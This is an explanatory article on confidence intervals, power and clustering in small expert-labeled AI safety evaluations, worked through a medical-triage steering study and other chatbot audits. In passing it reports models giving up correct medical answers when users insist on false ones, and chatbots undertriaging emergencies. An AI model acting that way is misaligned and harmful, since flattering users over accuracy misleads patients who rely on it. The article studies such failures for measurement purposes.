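# Statistical power and uncertainty in small expert-labeled safety evaluations

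## What a small expert-labeled safety evaluation measures

An expert-labeled safety evaluation tests an AI system against the judgments of specialists. The evaluators gather examples, such as patient messages or chatbot conversations, and ask one or more physicians, psychiatrists or security engineers to judge each one. These judgments are called expert labels. The evaluators then run the system on the same examples and count how often it does what the experts think it should.

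Most small expert-labeled safety evaluations use a few dozen to a few hundred examples, and a different set of examples would have given a somewhat different score. Statistical methods quantify this uncertainty by giving a range of plausible true values around the score. They also give a study's power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists.

### Why the test sets are small, and what rests on them

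For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges between chatbots and simulated users. The evaluation of mental-health chatbot guardrails in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) has 294 conversations, and two people rated 94 of them. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 150 conversations per chatbot, from 15 opening messages sent ten times each. It has no formal power calculation.

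Expert time is one reason these evaluations are small. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) list the availability of cases, time and funding as the practical limits on size, and note that these limits often stem from the need for human review. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, needed 20 clinicians to write scoring guides for 823 clinical cases, and estimate that a language model writes such guides at roughly a thousandth of the cost. Large expert-labeled sets exist, but they require an organization's resources. The 1,100 consultation tasks in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) required 12,747 expert annotations, an average of three for each treatment option.

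The other reason is that hazards (examples that truly contain the problem the system should catch) are rare in real use. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and about 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A psychiatrist reading messages at random would need to read about 200,000 to find 100 with signs of suicidal thinking or intent. Evaluators therefore write hazards themselves or search for them. OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw out bad responses, had clinicians compare models on sets of 507 to 677 items, and warned that the resulting error rates do not represent normal traffic.

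People use such numbers to make important decisions. OpenAI uses clinician-built evaluations to assess new models before release. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two, instead of going to an emergency department, in 52% of emergencies. They argued that such tools may warrant safety evaluation before they reach the market, as medical devices do. The study has 960 responses, but the 52% is 33 of the 64 responses to four vignettes (short written cases) about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes.

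### The running example: four attempts to correct missed hazards

Most of the calculations that follow use numbers from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal states could tell hazardous messages from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's written answers flagged fewer than half of the hazards. The researchers wanted to know whether intervening on those internal states could close the gap.

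The evaluation used 400 cases, of which 144 were hazards and 256 were harmless. One physician wrote 200 of them, 132 hazards and 68 harmless cases, across 18 categories that ranged in size from 16 cases for prescription problems to 2 each for suicide risk and cardiac emergency. The other 200 were real, de-identified messages from patient encounters in Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, and only 12 of these were hazards. Three physicians independently labeled every case and settled their disagreements by consensus.

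The test asked two small language models whether a case contained a hazard and what to do about it, and they replied in free text. A keyword parser, which searches for fixed phrases, then classified each reply. It recorded a detected hazard if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911", "ambulance" or "same day", and no detected hazard if it found no phrase on its lists.

The researchers tried four methods of correction:

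- Concept steering worked on Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers overrode the values of the 20 concepts most closely tied to the hazard at hand.
- Sparse autoencoder steering worked on Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal states into thousands of separate features. The researchers fixed 20 hazard-related features at the levels typical of hazards that Qwen caught.
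- Activation patching, also on Qwen, began with a search for the layer at which caught and missed hazards looked most different. The researchers then pushed the model's state at that layer in the direction of the caught ones.
- Truthfulness separator vector steering applied much the same push at the layer where the classifier had done best, at several strengths.

For each method, the researchers counted corrections (hazards the model had missed and now caught) and disruptions (hazards it had caught and now missed). Concept steering, at the setting they rated best, produced 17 corrections and 25 disruptions. Sparse autoencoder steering changed no verdict on any hazard. The truthfulness vector did best, with 19 corrections and 4 disruptions at its highest strength.

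### The two-by-two table

Everything in a test of this kind starts from four counts. These are Qwen's before any correction:

| | Qwen flags a hazard | Qwen flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say hazard | 65 (caught) | 79 (missed) | 144 |
| Experts say harmless | 40 (false alarms) | 216 (left alone) | 256 |
| Total | 105 | 295 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of hazards the system catches, 65/144 or 45%. Specificity is the share of harmless examples it leaves alone, 216/256 or 84%. The base rate is the share of examples that are hazards, 144/400 or 36%. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, defines sensitivity and specificity the same way. It uses the term "reference standard" for the standard in the rows, meaning the best available method for establishing whether the condition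 is present.

Sensitivity depends only on the top row, the 144 hazardous cases. Removing all 256 harmless cases or adding ten thousand more would leave it at 65/144. Any claim about catching hazards therefore rests on 144 examples, 132 of which were written by one physician. The other 12 came from real messages, and Qwen caught 3 of them. At a base rate of 6%, collecting 144 real hazards would have required labeling about 2,400 messages, with three physicians labeling each one. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* also has few positive cases. Its agreement figure for the medication rule covers 94 conversations but depends on only five positive ones.

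The 36% base rate results from how the researchers assembled the set, and it affects any figure that combines the rows. Over all 400 cases, 62% of Qwen's alarms (65 of 105) were for true hazards, compared with 14% (3 of 21) among the real messages. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. Qwen gave the right verdict on 86.5% of the real messages (173 of 200), but a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 94%.

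The 45% is an estimate. The EQUATOR Network's *24. Estimates of accuracy*, part of a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, states that such studies never determine a test's true sensitivity, and that the estimate is less precise when there are fewer participants. Researchers usually express this imprecision as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. For Qwen's sensitivity, Basu and colleagues give 37% to 53%. Several formulas exist for such intervals, and the choice between them matters when there are few hazards.

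### Four kinds of claim

What a study needs depends on what its authors want to say, because different claims have different rivals to rule out.

To support a claim that a system catches at least 90% of hazards, an evaluation must exclude a true sensitivity below 90%, and only the hazardous cases in its sample provide evidence about sensitivity. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen real conversations and confirmed a risk of suicide or self-harm in six. The language model that screens conversations for review had flagged all six. Its observed sensitivity was therefore 100%, but the confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%, so the result is compatible with a screen that misses four in ten hazards.

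A claim about the harm rate uses every trial. The harm rate is the probability that a model produces a harmful output on one trial of a stated test procedure, and the evidence has to exclude a rate above the stated level. If a trial is a random conversation with Ash, and the harm is a user at risk who gets no crisis resources, then Stamatis and colleagues saw no harm in 600 trials and could put the rate below about 0.5%. This sounds far stronger than "at least 54%", mostly because risk was rare. Only 1% of the conversations contained any, so a chatbot that ignored every user in danger would have had a harm rate of about 1%.

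To claim that method A beats method B, one has to rule out that they are equally good and A was lucky in its examples. Hazards on which both methods get the same result don't help show which is better. The claim also depends on what B is. Basu and colleagues compared their steering with no steering and with a push in a random direction, since any disturbance will flip some answers. They ran out of computing time for the random comparison at the highest strength, which produced 19 corrections. The data at that strength therefore support the claim that steering beats no steering more directly than the claim that it beats a random push.

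The claim that a method or factor makes no difference is the hardest to support, because it requires evidence against every difference large enough to matter. Failing to find a difference does not provide that evidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the patient's race in their vignettes and found no significant effect. ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 17.0% of cases with Black patients and 14.3% with white patients. They also reported that their data were compatible with a rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients, and said that this precluded definitive conclusions about equity. Yet in their discussion they describe the tool as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases", which a range that wide cannot support.

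### Null hypothesis, errors and power

In a hypothetical test of such a claim, an existing monitor catches half of all hazards, and its developers try a new version on 20 labeled hazards. The null hypothesis, which they have to rule out, is that the new version also catches half. Before seeing the results, they decide to announce an improvement if it catches 15 or more.

If the null hypothesis is true, each hazard is a coin toss, and the chance of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%. This is the probability of a false positive, an announced improvement that does not exist. By convention researchers tolerate up to 5%. (A bar of 14 would have let through 5.8%.)

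Suppose the new version truly catches 70%, a large gain. It will catch 14 of the 20 hazards on average, one short of the bar, and will reach 15 only 42% of the time. That 42% is the study's power to detect an improvement of this size. In the other 58% of cases, the developers get a false negative and may well drop a better monitor. With 80 hazards and a bar of 50, the risk of a false positive is still about 2%, but the power is about 94%. Researchers conventionally call a study underpowered if its power is below 80% for the smallest effect that would matter.

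Published papers usually report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In the monitor example, 15 catches out of 20 would give p = 0.021. McKinney and colleagues caution that a p-value under 0.05 does not establish that a difference is real, large or clinically meaningful. Medical papers, including Basu and colleagues', use "false negative" for a hazard that the system missed, which is an error about one message. In hypothesis testing, the term refers to an error about the whole study.

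### Errors that more examples do not reduce

Confidence intervals and power calculations deal with sampling error, the chance variation that comes from which examples are in the set, and more examples reduce it. The FDA guidance distinguishes sampling error from bias, a systematic tendency for results to be too high or too low, and notes that adding subjects does not reduce bias. Wrong labels are one source of bias. If the physicians share a mistaken view of a drug interaction, they will apply it to the next thousand cases too. Where experts disagree, the standard is uncertain.

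Scoring is another source of error, and in the running example it outweighs sampling error. The parser's lists included phrases addressed to the patient, such as "call your doctor" and "contact your provider". But Qwen had been told that a care coordinator had passed on the message, so it often wrote about the patient in the third person ("contact the patient's healthcare provider"), and the parser counted those replies as missed hazards. When Basu and colleagues refined the parser, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, far outside the original interval of 37% to 53%. The flaw probably also biases the measured effect of the methods, although Basu and colleagues argue that it does not, because it affects steered and unsteered answers alike. The refined parser finds 39 missed hazards where the original found 79. By that count, about half of the errors that the methods were supposed to correct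 were adequate replies in unexpected words, and "correcting" one of those only changes its phrasing.

The answer format can similarly distort the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the four emergency vignettes behind the 52% figure. Under the original exam-style format, which required one of four letters, the models rated the emergencies too low in 17% of responses. With a patient-style rewrite, the rate was 50% for free-text answers and 21% when the models had to choose a letter. All the free-text failures were advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring placed in the "24 to 48 hours" category.

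The measured detection rate may also depend on where the examples come from. Qwen caught 47% of the hazards that the physician wrote and 25% (3 of 12) of those in real messages. With so few real hazards, the gap may be due to chance, or patients may describe danger less clearly than doctors do. Another 500 vignettes by the same physician would narrow the interval around the 47% but not the one around the 25%.

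## Putting a confidence interval on sensitivity

The interval of 37% to 53% around Qwen's sensitivity is calculated from only two numbers, the 144 hazards tested and the 65 caught. When a study has dozens of hazards caught and dozens missed, as here, the available formulas give nearly the same interval. They give very different intervals when there are only 12 hazards, or when the system catches almost all of them, and small safety evaluations often meet both conditions.

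### The textbook interval and why it fails

Suppose a system would catch a share p of all hazards of some kind, and evaluators draw n of those hazards at random. They score each caught hazard 1 and each missed hazard 0. The variance of one such score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and p. By the central limit theorem, the observed share follows a bell curve around p when n is large, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p in 95% of studies. Nobody knows p, so the textbook method puts the observed share, written p̂, in its place:

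p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

This is the Wald interval. For Qwen, p̂ is 65/144, or 0.451, and the standard error is √(0.451 × 0.549 / 144) = 0.0415. The interval extends 8.1 percentage points each way, from 37.0% to 53.3%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this formula to AI researchers when most question-and-answer benchmarks came without error bars. The formula relies on two approximations, the bell curve and the use of p̂ for p. Both are good for benchmarks as large as the ones Miller had in mind, such as a mathematics test with 5,000 questions.

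The Wald interval is unreliable with only 12 hazards. A system that truly catches 95% of hazards has a 54% chance of catching all 12. The estimated standard error is then √(1 × 0 / 12) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. It has zero width and excludes the true value. Across all possible results, the Wald interval contains the true sensitivity in only 46% of such studies. This percentage is called the method's coverage, and it should be 95%. If the system catches 11 of 12, the interval's upper limit is an impossible 107%.

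Testing more hazards improves the Wald interval's coverage, but slowly when true sensitivity is close to 0% or 100%. For a system that catches 98% of hazards, a Wald interval from 100 hazards contains the true sensitivity about 87% of the time, mainly because the system catches all 100 in 13% of studies.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the bell curve but does not substitute p̂ for p. For each candidate value of p, one works out the standard error that this value implies, and checks whether the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The interval is the set of candidates that pass. Since the condition (p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n is a quadratic in p, it has a solution on paper. With z = 1.96, the limits are:

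[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

The interval's midpoint equals (caught + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), as though the evaluators had added about two caught and two missed hazards to their data. This pulls the interval away from 0% and 100% and keeps its width from shrinking to zero.

The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average, but not at every true sensitivity. Twelve hazards can produce only 13 different results, so coverage jumps when the true sensitivity crosses a limit of one result's interval. Coverage is 98% when the true sensitivity is 95%, but only 84% when it is 98.6%, because the interval for 11 of 12 hazards detected stops at 98.5%.

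The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the sensitivity at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit is the sensitivity at which a result at least as bad would have that probability. Software solves for both. If the system catches all n positive cases, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n).

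A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is constructed to contain the true sensitivity at least 95% of the time, whatever its value. Its coverage is usually higher than 95%, which makes the interval wider than necessary. In the audit of the chatbot Ash, the screen flagged all six conversations with a confirmed risk. The audit gave the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for sensitivity, which is 54% (0.025^(1/6)), whereas Wilson's formula would have given 61%.

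A Bayesian interval treats the unknown sensitivity, p, as having a probability distribution. This distribution describes what the evaluators believe before the test (the prior), and they then update it with the data. The prior is usually a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), where the numbers a and b set its shape. The probability of catching x hazards and missing n − x is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the updated distribution is also a beta, with a + x and b + n − x in place of a and b. The beta-binomial interval is the middle 95% of this updated distribution. Given the prior, the sensitivity has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which is how people often wrongly interpret confidence intervals.

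The choice of prior should be justified when there are few data. Setting a = b = 1 treats all sensitivities as equally likely before any data are seen. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, sets a = b = 0.5 and puts more weight near 0% and 100%. For a system that catches 12 of 12, the lower limit is 75% with the first prior and 81% with the second.

Priors built from earlier data can do more harm. Steerling-8B, the concept-based model in the running example, caught 47 of the 132 hazards that the physician wrote. If an evaluator used this result as the prior for the 12 hazards from real messages, of which the model caught 4, the interval would be about 28% to 44%, the same as from pooling all 144 hazards. Almost all of its apparent precision about real messages would come from assuming that real and written hazards are equally easy to catch.

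### Three worked cases

The table applies the four formulas to Qwen's 65 of 144, to Steerling's 4 of 12 real-message hazards, and to a hypothetical system that catches 12 of 12. The Bayesian row uses the prior with a = b = 1.

| Interval | 65 of 144 | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 37.0% to 53.3% | 6.7% to 60.0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 37.2% to 53.3% | 13.8% to 60.9% | 75.8% to 100% |
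| Clopper-Pearson | 36.8% to 53.6% | 9.9% to 65.1% | 73.5% to 100% |
| Beta-binomial | 37.2% to 53.3% | 13.9% to 61.4% | 75.3% to 99.8% |

For 65 of 144, the choice of formula hardly matters. All four give an interval from 37% to 53% or 54%, and their endpoints differ by about half a percentage point.

For 4 of 12, the Wilson interval has a midpoint of (4 + 1.92)/(12 + 3.84), or 37.4%, and runs from 13.8% to 60.9%. The result is consistent with a model that catches one in seven real hazards and with one that catches three in five. Basu and colleagues report 12.1% to 63.0% and label it a Wilson interval. Their interval for Qwen's 3 of 12 is also wider than the Wilson formula gives (7.0% to 59.1%, rather than 8.9% to 53.2%). Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion, but a reader with the counts can check a published interval in a minute.

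The 12 of 12 column is where a bad formula does real damage. The three usable methods all say that the system may miss about a quarter of hazards. They also differ enough to decide a borderline claim: "at least 75%" passes with Wilson and fails with Clopper-Pearson. Evaluators should therefore name their method before they see the data. (The beta-binomial upper limit of 99.8% is an artifact of cutting 2.5% from each end of the distribution. When a system has missed nothing, some analysts cut only from the lower end.)

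The Wilson interval is a sensible default for reporting how a system performed. Clopper-Pearson is better for a guarantee, such as a minimum sensitivity that a regulator or hospital will rely on, because its stated error rate holds even when sensitivity is near 100%, where Wilson's coverage dips. A Bayesian interval is useful when evaluators have relevant earlier data and can defend the prior, or when they need a probability to use in a decision. The Wald interval's only advantage is its simple formula.

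### What simulations show below 100 examples

Coverage can change erratically with the sample size and the true value, so calculating it for only one combination can mislead. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods to choose the defaults for evalstats, an open-source statistics package for small AI evaluations. For pass/fail scores, Arawjo used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true pass rate.

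| Method | Coverage with 15 examples | Coverage over all sample sizes | Worst single setting | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69% | 83% | 17% | 18 points |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69% | 83% | 17% | 18 points |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 91% | 21 points |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 96% | 96% | 89% | 20 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% | 95% | 23 points |

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores from 10 to 100 examples. The Jeffreys interval did marginally better on a score that combines width and coverage, and Arawjo chose Wilson over it only to keep the package's methods frequentist, so either is defensible. Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's, a modest increase for guaranteed coverage of at least the nominal level.

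Wald's averages were poor partly because seven of the 12 pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from real benchmark results, Wald's coverage with 15 examples was 85%. The formula would work better for a system that catches half of all hazards than these simulations suggest. But safety evaluators mostly hope to report sensitivities above 90% or harm rates of a few percent, so they need to know how it performs at extreme rates.

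Despite its reputation for working anywhere, the bootstrap gives a zero-width interval for sensitivity when the system caught every hazard in the dataset. To bootstrap a sensitivity, one draws n hazards with replacement from the n in the dataset, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. One computes the sensitivity of this resample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the system caught 12 of 12, every resample has a sensitivity of 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

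The bootstrap is also unreliable when the score isn't perfect. Resampling n pass/fail results is equivalent to tossing a coin n times with probability p̂ of heads, so the resampled sensitivities have a standard error of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This is also Wald's standard error, which is why the first two rows of the table match. Refinements did not fix the problem for pass/fail scores. The bias-corrected bootstrap covered the true value 68% of the time with 15 examples, and the plain version still reached only 91% with 100. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 examples. One variant, which adds a little random noise to each resample, did maintain its coverage on graded scores such as one-to-five ratings, but its intervals became needlessly wide as samples grew. Miller had also called the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary scores because the central limit theorem is sufficient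 for large benchmarks, but both methods fail below 100 examples.

Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples, although Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for as few as 10. The 12 real-message hazards fall below the 15-example cutoff. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals can still be calculated correctly for 12 hazards, but they are so wide that they mainly show how little can be learned from the data.

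### When examples are related

These formulas all treat hazards as independent. The physician's 132 hazards fall into 18 categories, including obstetric emergencies (13 hazards) and drug interactions (9). If Qwen detects one obstetric emergency, it is probably more likely to detect another. The thirteenth case then provides less information than the first, and an interval that treats all 13 as independent is too narrow. The same problem arises whenever test cases come in related groups, or clusters, such as several cases from the same patient, conversation or template.

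Suppose each cluster has m hazards, and the results of any two hazards in a cluster have a correlation ρ. (At ρ = 0 the results are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the system catches either all of a cluster or none.) Write σ² for the variance of a single score. The variance of the total score is nσ² plus a contribution of ρσ² for each hazard paired with each of its m − 1 companions, which comes to nσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets:

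design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of hazards by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent hazards that would carry as much information as the actual sample. In the running example, m averages 132/18 = 7.33. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.63 and the effective sample size would be about 81.

The true reduction in effective sample size would be somewhat larger because the categories differ in size. Large categories contain most of the hazards, so the average hazard is in a category larger than the plain average of 7.33. Averaging category size over hazards instead of over categories gives 9.4, which lowers the effective sample size to about 72. Qwen caught 62 of these 132 hazards, or 47%. Its Wilson interval is 39% to 55% if the hazards are independent, and about 36% to 58% with an effective sample size of either 81 or 72.

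The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With categories of equal size, a ρ of 0.3 would leave about 46 effective hazards, and a ρ of 1 would leave 18. Basu and colleagues have released the written cases and the models' outputs, so anyone can estimate the correlation from them. Writing more cases in the same 18 categories would help only up to a limit, which at ρ = 0.1 is 18/0.1 = 180 effective hazards. New categories would raise that limit.

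Clustered standard errors estimate the correction from the data instead of assuming a value for ρ. Miller's formula starts with the ordinary variance of the average score. For each pair of examples in the same cluster, it adds the product of their scores' differences from the overall average, doubled because each pair counts once in each order and divided by n². If examples in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the examples' results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. For instance, if Qwen had caught all 13 obstetric emergencies and the pairs in the other categories had cancelled out, that one category would have raised the standard error from 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points.

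Miller found that the correction could be large on real benchmarks. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was just over three. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 1.1, so the correction isn't always large.

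An alternative is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of single examples. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used it on a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, generated from 200 original prompts. The resampling was done on the 200 families, each made up of an original prompt and all its descendants. One model, Olmo-3.1-32B, gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts, with an interval of 12.2% to 15.2%. Treating the translated prompts as independent would have given an interval of roughly plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. The published interval is about as wide as one computed from 2,000 independent prompts.

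The cluster bootstrap fails in the same way as the ordinary bootstrap when all results agree. None of Olmo's answers to the 200 original prompts was harmful, and Neuwinger and colleagues report an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for that result is 1.9%.

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both estimate variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, so 18 categories provide about as little information for this as 18 independent examples would. A practical compromise for a set of this size is to use the calculation above, which means choosing a plausible ρ, dividing the sample size by the design effect, applying Wilson's formula to the reduced number, and reporting how the interval changes with ρ.

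Whether the categories should count as clusters depends on the claim. If the claim covers exactly these 18 types of hazard, in these proportions, a new study would use the same types, so differences between them are not sampling error. If the 18 types stand in for the many kinds of danger that patients may describe, the choice of types adds sampling error, and the interval has to include it. The interval cannot include variation from the choice of author. One physician wrote all 132 cases, so there is only one cluster at that level, and we cannot estimate from these data how much another physician's cases would differ.

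### Why repeated runs do not replace new prompts

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Running each prompt many times takes much less work than writing and labeling new ones, and it is the most common source of clusters in AI evaluations. For example, the study of how chatbots behave after users decline to be redirected to help used only 15 different opening messages for its 150 conversations with each chatbot.

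Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from the model's randomness on a given prompt. With n prompts and K runs of each, it is:

( variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K ) / n

Running each prompt more times reduces only the second term, the variance within prompts. In Miller's example, the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the variance between prompts 1/12 and the variance within them 1/6. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, 15 messages with ten runs each give about the same precision as 38 independent conversations, and unlimited runs would raise that to 45.

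There is often less to gain with real models, because they answer most prompts the same way every time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) gave four small models 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls randomness). A model judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority of the 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts. Agreement with the majority of the five runs at the same temperature ranged from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at temperature one.

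This figure limits how much the extra runs can improve an estimate of the overall refusal rate. If runs match their prompt's majority 92.5% of the time on average, the variance within prompts is at most about 0.925 × 0.075, or 0.07. Llama refused 83% of the time overall, so the total variance was 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14, and at least about half of it was between prompts. The design effect formula then implies that 20 runs of one prompt give no more information about the overall rate than single runs of about two different prompts.

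Larsen instead stresses that single runs are unreliable, which is right for some purposes. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received different labels on different runs. Testing whether a particular request can ever produce a harmful answer takes many runs, since an attacker can keep trying. Among the prompts that received full help at least once, the median expected number of attempts to get it was two. A single run may also misjudge an individual prompt, but errors in both directions partly cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts.

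Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise without extra runs, unless people will use the model at that setting. Doing so changes the behavior under study and can increase the variance between prompts, which repeated runs cannot reduce. A prompt that the model handles correctly 60% of the time becomes one it always handles correctly, and a 40% prompt becomes one it always fails. In one of Miller's examples, this rounding triples the variance between prompts. Labels can also still vary at temperature zero. In Larsen's tests, they did so for 5% to 12% of prompts, because of small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and inconsistency in the judge.

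The case for adding new prompts is stronger when the differences between prompts are larger. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five models abandon a correct medical answer when a user insists on a false one, using 1.2 million trials on 500 questions. When users challenged an answer the model had already given, the odds of the model giving in were about 16 times higher for a question prone to this failure than for an average question, and 5.6 times higher for a model prone to it than for an average model. The choice of questions could therefore affect the measured rate more than the choice of models.

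### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

An evaluation that runs each of its prompts many times can measure very precisely how well a system does on those prompts, but only roughly how well it would do on the whole population of similar prompts from which they could have come. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

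Qwen's benchmark sensitivity is the average share of these 144 hazards that it would catch over infinitely many runs, so the only uncertainty comes from the model's own randomness. Basu and colleagues obtained the 65 catches from one run at temperature one. A different seed might have produced a few more or fewer, and repeated runs could settle the figure almost completely. The generalized sensitivity would remain uncertain, because its estimate also depends on which hazards ended up in the test. The interval of 37% to 53% is for the generalized sensitivity, though the clusters probably make it somewhat too narrow. It is too wide for the benchmark sensitivity.

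Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the work. In those pairs, one model was better on the benchmark questions, but there was not enough data to show that it would be better on similar new ones. Most safety claims are about future users, so they require an estimate of generalized accuracy.

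To estimate it, Keller and colleagues propose generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the probability p that a system succeeds on item i satisfies:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β + uᵢ

Here β describes the system's overall ability and uᵢ the easiness of the item. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which lets the right side take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The model assumes that all the uᵢ come from one bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width from the data, instead of treating each uᵢ as a separate unknown. Statisticians call uᵢ a random intercept. Further terms can represent categories, several systems or experimental conditions. Ping and colleagues used random intercepts for both questions and models, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used one for each prompt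 because it ran every prompt under several conditions.

In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, mixed models produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, with similar estimates. Mixed models also separate inconsistency on a given item from differences between items. The tested language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, but their results on the table questions varied less from run to run and more from question to question. In a safety test, results like those on the table questions would call for more prompts, and results like those on the fallacy questions for more runs. Estimates of item difficulty can also expose faulty items. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to the difficulty estimated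 from the language models' answers.

The extra precision depends on assumptions, chiefly that item difficulties follow a bell curve, and a small evaluation provides little data to check them. Qwen's baseline test used one model and one run per hazard, so its data cannot distinguish a hard hazard from an unlucky run, which makes it impossible to estimate an intercept for each hazard. Estimating an intercept for each of the 18 categories is possible, but the estimated spread between categories would be rough. Arawjo notes that Keller and colleagues themselves caution that very small benchmarks limit what any method from this school of statistics can achieve. The statistical model also generalizes only to items like those in the test, so fitting it to the written hazards would reveal little about real messages.

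## What a test with no failures shows

A model that refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test has an observed harm rate of 0%, but its true harm rate may still be several failures per thousand requests. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit on the true rate, and the formula for that limit is simple when there are no failures.

### The exact limit and the rule of three

Suppose a model produces a harmful output with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. It gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a harm rate of 1% has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 trials, so a clean result all but excludes that rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance, so the same result can't exclude 0.1%. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of a clean result is exactly 5%:

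(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 trials with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which puts the whole 5% error at the upper end. The two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there and has an upper limit of 0.71%, so a report should state which one it uses.

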